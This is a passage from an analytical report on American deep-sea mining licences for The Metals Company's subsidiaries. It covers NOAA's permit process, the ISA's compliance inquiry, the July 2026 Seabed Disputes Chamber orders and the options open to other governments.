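On 9 November the company said it expected NOAA to decide on the licence and permit by mid-December, Marine Technology News reported. NOAA had announced no decision by 5 December. The five stages suggest that the decision will be about certification, because NOAA cannot grant the permit until it has finished the impact statement. The company had earlier forecast that the whole process would end by March 2027, according to Mining Connection, but by August it was reporting a delay (Williams, 2026, *TMC the metals (NASDAQ:TMC) Posts Earnings Results, Misses Expectations By $0.08 EPS*). If NOAA certifies in mid-December and takes the full 180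 days, the draft impact statement will appear in June 2027. The company aims to begin production in the last quarter of that year, so it would then have about six months to get its permit and start up the equipment.

NOAA has already certified a separate TMC USA application, which covers only exploration. On 30 September 2026 the Conservation Council for Hawaiʻi and the Center for Biological Diversity sued over that decision. They argue that NOAA broke the act's rules on public participation by withholding studies of the environmental effects and evidence that the company qualifies. Two months earlier, American officials had told the ISA Council that their system rests on strong environmental and transparency standards. A win for the groups would probably force NOAA to release the documents and repeat the certification. It would not stop the United States from licensing mines in the Area,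 because the groups do not dispute that power in their suit.

A second American programme covers federal waters, which lie outside the Area. In November a company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres there, about 19 cents an acre, according to Tomassoni's *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (2026). Ten days later Common Dreams' *After First Deep-Sea Mining Auction, Court Affirms 'Reckless' Trump Plan Violates US* (2026) reported that a federal court had halted the administration's Pacific plans because regulators had not assessed the risks to endangered species. The ruling appears to concern the federal-waters programme, but the Endangered Species Act also applies to federal agencies' actions on the high seas, so opponents could bring a similar claim against a NOAA permit.

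### What American law requires

| | The 1980 act | The ISA's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | NOAA must prepare an impact statement and refuse a permit if it expects a significant adverse effect. | The contractor prepares the impact statement. Thresholds and unmined reference zones are still under negotiation. |
| Monitoring | The company must monitor its effects and accept federal observers on its ships. | ISA inspectors, on board or remote |
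| Liability | Fines, and suspension or loss of the permit. No compensation scheme for damage to the seabed. | The contractor pays for damage from wrongful acts, without a cap. The ISA plans a compensation fund. |
| Revenue | No royalty | A royalty and an equalisation payment, at rates not yet agreed |

The environmental test may be less strict than it looks, depending on the area over which NOAA measures a "significant" effect. If a mine destroys everything in its path, the effect might still be judged insignificant when measured against the whole Clarion-Clipperton Zone.

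In 1980 Congress paired the act with a tax of 3.75% on a fifth of the metal's market value, or 0.75% of the total, and meant to share the proceeds with other countries under a future treaty. The tax lapsed in 1990, before any mining took place. On the example mine, which produces $1.8 billion of metal a year, it would have raised $13.5 million annually, compared with $36 million from a 2% ISA royalty. A company mining under an American permit today would owe ordinary corporate tax but no payment to be shared with other countries.

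The act was written for crewed ships. A federal observer in a control van can watch a tethered collector's screens, but would learn very little aboard a ship that had sent untethered robots to the bottom. NOAA could make up for this at certification by treating the control software as part of the technology it has to assess, though the act does not require it to.

### Does common heritage bind the United States?

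The American argument is that a treaty does not bind a state that never joined it, and that before UNCLOS the deep seabed was simply the floor of the high seas. The 1958 Convention on the High Seas, which the United States ratified, lists freedoms such as fishing and laying cables, but the list is open. When the International Law Commission drafted the list, it mentioned seabed exploitation but left it out only because the activity did not yet matter in practice. A state is also not bound by a customary rule if it objects while the rule is forming and keeps objecting. The 1980 act calls seabed mining a freedom of the high seas, and the United States voted against UNCLOS in 1982.

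The other side relies on customary law, and its best evidence is the United States' own conduct. The United States voted for the UN General Assembly's 1970 declaration on common heritage, which passed by 108 votes to none. It also signed the 1994 Agreement and was a provisional member of the ISA until 1998. The other industrialised states that passed their own seabed laws in the 1980s all later joined UNCLOS. Nobody has mined commercially under a national licence, so no practice supports the supposed freedom to mine outside the regime.

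American lawyers answer the 1970 vote by pointing out that, according to the act, the United States expected a later treaty to define common heritage, and that it never accepted the definition that emerged. This argument works better against the ISA's licensing monopoly than against the basic ban on appropriation, which the act respects by disclaiming any American ownership of the seabed. The ISA therefore has a much stronger case that nobody can acquire exclusive rights to a site without international agreement than that common heritage obliges Americans to apply to it for a licence.

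An American permit also gives investors limited protection. It keeps other American companies off the site, but it has no force against a Chinese or Indian contractor that wants the same nodules. NOAA does not have to resolve these problems before it issues a permit. The act requires it to check for conflicts with treaties in force for the United States, and UNCLOS is not one of them.

### The compliance inquiry

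The ISA has no power over TMC USA, so it turned to the contractors in the same corporate group. In July 2025 the Council asked the Legal and Technical Commission to look into contractors whose "direct or indirect actions" might breach their duty to work within the UNCLOS framework. The Secretary-General wrote to every contractor in January 2026, and all of them replied that nothing had put them at risk of non-compliance. NORI also said that the Council's decision was unlawful.

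The Commission singled out NORI and TOML. On 16 March it asked NORI three questions, which ITLOS's *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026), the order by the Tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber, sets out:

- Had it done or planned anything, directly or indirectly, that might help someone appropriate part of the Area outside UNCLOS?
- Had it done or planned anything inconsistent with its exclusive rights in its contract area?
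- Had it shared exploration data with anyone outside the contract?

The question about data is the hardest for the company. The Metals Company said that its American application draws on more than a decade of baseline studies, and for most of that time the group's legal basis for working in the zone was its ISA contracts. Greenpeace told the Council in July that NORI's data had directly informed the American applications. The ISA would still have to show which clause stops a contractor from passing its own data to a sister company. It would also have to show why NORI is responsible for the conduct of a separate legal person, where the unfinished test of effective control matters again. If one parent can give orders to both NORI and TMC USA, it is difficult to treat NORI as uninvolved.

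NORI did not answer the questions. On 21 April it asked the Commission for the inquiry's legal basis and procedure. The Commission's chair replied three weeks later that she could not take a position alone while the Commission was out of session, and the 31 May deadline stayed in place. On 5 June NORI brought a case against the ISA before the Chamber, and TOML brought a parallel case.

### The orders of 18 July 2026

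These were the first contested cases in the Chamber's history. NORI asked the Chamber to suspend the inquiry until a final judgment and to keep it from influencing the extension of NORI's contract, which would expire on 22 July.

The ISA's contract with NORI almost lapsed by accident. On 29 June the Chamber's president asked both sides not to do anything that might undermine a later order. The ISA's lawyers interpreted this request so broadly that they advised the Commission to stop considering the extension NORI wanted. The Commission resumed a week later.

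The judges first had to decide whether they could hear the case, because UNCLOS bars the Chamber from reviewing how the ISA uses its discretion. They reasoned that they could still examine whether the ISA had followed due process, since fair procedure is not a matter of discretion. They then found it plausible that NORI had a right to know the case against it and to respond. They also found a real and imminent risk to that right, because money cannot make up for losing the chance to take part in a decision. The ISA had promised to respect due process, but only in general terms, and had not answered NORI's request for clarification.

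The Chamber did not suspend the inquiry. It unanimously ordered the ISA to follow due process in both the inquiry and the extension, and to explain the procedure and the questions well enough for NORI to give meaningful answers within a reasonable time. Both sides had to cooperate, avoid aggravating the dispute and report on compliance by 31 August. OGEL's *Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd v International Seabed Authority* (2026) summarises the order for TOML, which concerns only the inquiry because TOML had no extension pending.

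Both sides claimed a win. The Metals Company's *TMC Welcomes Unanimous Decisions* (2026) stressed that the measures protect its subsidiaries' rights, while Greenpeace Canada (2026) stressed that the judges had refused to stop the investigation. Antsygina (2026), in *The Order That Changed More Than It Granted*, seems right to conclude that the inquiry can go on but the ISA now carries the heavier burden. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) calls the cases the first judicial examination of the limits of the ISA's discretion. They will matter beyond this dispute. For example, a contractor whose robots the ISA orders to stop could demand the data and criteria behind the order, and take the matter to the tribunal in Hamburg if the ISA did not supply them.

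The judges also wrote, in the ISA's favour, that common heritage "determines the legal status of the Area and its resources", and that a contractor acquires no independent title to those resources. Supporters of the ISA will quote the first remark against Washington, because a place's legal status should be the same for everyone. But the United States was not before the Chamber, and the judges did not consider whether the principle binds non-parties.

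The Council granted NORI's extension on 20 July, two days after the orders and two days before the contract expired. France, Germany and Switzerland were among the states that recorded reservations. The Council then gave the Commission until the end of the second part of its 2027 session to supply the information the judges had ordered. NORI can hardly answer before it has that information, so NOAA may well rule on the permit before the ISA finishes its inquiry.

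The Council may have created another problem for itself in the same decision by welcoming the naming of contractors that need further attention and asking the Secretary-General to keep naming them each year. The judges had just pointed to a 2024 paper in which the Commission admitted that no rule expressly allows the ISA to publicly name contractors it has not found in breach.

If the inquiry finds a breach, the heaviest penalty is the loss of the contracts. This threat is strongest now, while the ISA route is the company's fallback in case the US government delays or a court intervenes. Once TMC USA holds a permit that American courts uphold, its parent could probably do without NORI's contract.

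ISA members also discussed asking the Chamber for an advisory opinion on mining outside UNCLOS. The Assembly or the Council can request one. An opinion that the United States is breaking the law would not be binding and would not sway the US government. The Council would do better to ask what UNCLOS parties must do when minerals, ships or companies involved in such mining come under their jurisdiction, because those governments would take the answer seriously.

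### The overlap with reserved areas

The American applications overlap the reserved areas by about 80,000 square kilometres. That is more than the 65,000 square kilometres TMC USA hopes to mine, so exploration claims or other applicants must account for some of the overlap. The African Group, China and Russia were among those who objected in July.

The Metals Company does not need Nauru or Tonga to get an American permit. If it mined under one, anything the two countries still received would depend on their private agreements with the company, and other developing states would lose the sites and the royalties.

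### What other governments could do

States could refuse to buy minerals mined outside the shared regime. UNCLOS already forbids its parties to recognise title to minerals taken from the Area outside its rules. Customs officers could easily identify a cargo of nodules, but refined nickel looks the same wherever it comes from. A boycott might also achieve little at first. A mine producing 2.25 million dry tonnes of nodules a year would yield about 31,500 tonnes of nickel, 4,500 tonnes of cobalt and 675,000 tonnes of manganese. The United States uses more nickel and cobalt than that, and roughly that much manganese, so it could absorb the first mine's output almost alone, but the second and third mines would need foreign buyers.

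Any state may close its ports to mining ships. This would inconvenience a mining operation but not stop it, because ships could supply the mine from Honolulu or San Diego.

**Withholding ships and insurance** looks more promising. Allseas, which owns the *Hidden Gem*, is based in Switzerland, an UNCLOS party that voiced reservations about NORI in July. UNCLOS makes its parties responsible for ensuring that their nationals' activities in the Area comply with Part XI, so Switzerland could forbid Allseas to take part. The 1980 act requires the mining vessel to be registered in the United States. That would remove the ship from the jurisdiction of Malta, its present flag state, but would not make Allseas American. Most of the clubs that insure the world's merchant fleet also operate from UNCLOS parties. Western governments used that leverage against Russian oil, but Russia responded by assembling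 a fleet with other insurers, and Washington could insure the mine itself.

No court has jurisdiction over the United States in a dispute over this mining, since it is outside UNCLOS and withdrew from the International Court of Justice's compulsory jurisdiction in the 1980s. A government that is party to UNCLOS could instead take another party to the Seabed Disputes Chamber for letting its companies help with the mining. Switzerland would be an obvious defendant, and so would Japan, where Pacific Metals has smelted a trial batch of The Metals Company's nodules. The threat of such a case might itself make a cautious government act.

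**Other countries could recognise US permits.** The 1980 act allows the United States to exchange recognition with other countries that license miners, as it did with several allies in the 1980s. Those allies are now UNCLOS parties and would breach the treaty by doing so again. Only non-parties, such as Israel and Turkey, can do so without breaching it.

Governments can combine several responses, but most will probably only protest. Few would risk a trade dispute with the United States over nodules. Switzerland and Japan matter most because the mine depends on them.

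### Do the machines make it easier to leave?

Automation makes it easier to explore for minerals outside the shared regime. A small crew can launch survey robots from an ordinary ship, and the data the robots collect doesn't pass through customs. Automation also removes people from the operation, which matters because a government can punish its own citizens for working on a mine it considers illegal. If a few Americans supervise a fleet from California, other governments have almost nobody to punish.

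Untethered robots would also make miners less dependent on shipowners. The Allseas method needs a vessel with a riser several kilometres long, and very few exist. The *Hidden Gem* is also due to work on a pilot project in Japan in early 2027, according to MarketBeat (2025). Day (2026), in *The Metals Company*, lists a definitive agreement with Allseas alongside the American permit among the company's milestones for the year. Robots that surface with their own load need only a ship with a deck and a crane, so a miner could charter a replacement for any ship that a government withdrew.

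Mining in bulk is different because the ore has to be shipped to a port with a smelter that can handle nodules. At 60,000 tonnes a cargo, 3 million wet tonnes a year means 50 voyages, nearly one a week. Better software would not remove the need for those ports. At present the likely destination is Japan, a party to UNCLOS, and the 1980 act lets NOAA approve processing abroad only under conditions. A plant in the United States would reduce this dependence far more than better robots would, because the ore could then go from the seabed to an American buyer without passing through any UNCLOS party.

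National licences are already the normal route for mining on the Moon. A miner that used lunar ice on site would never need a foreign port or refinery, so other governments could refuse it a launch site but little else.
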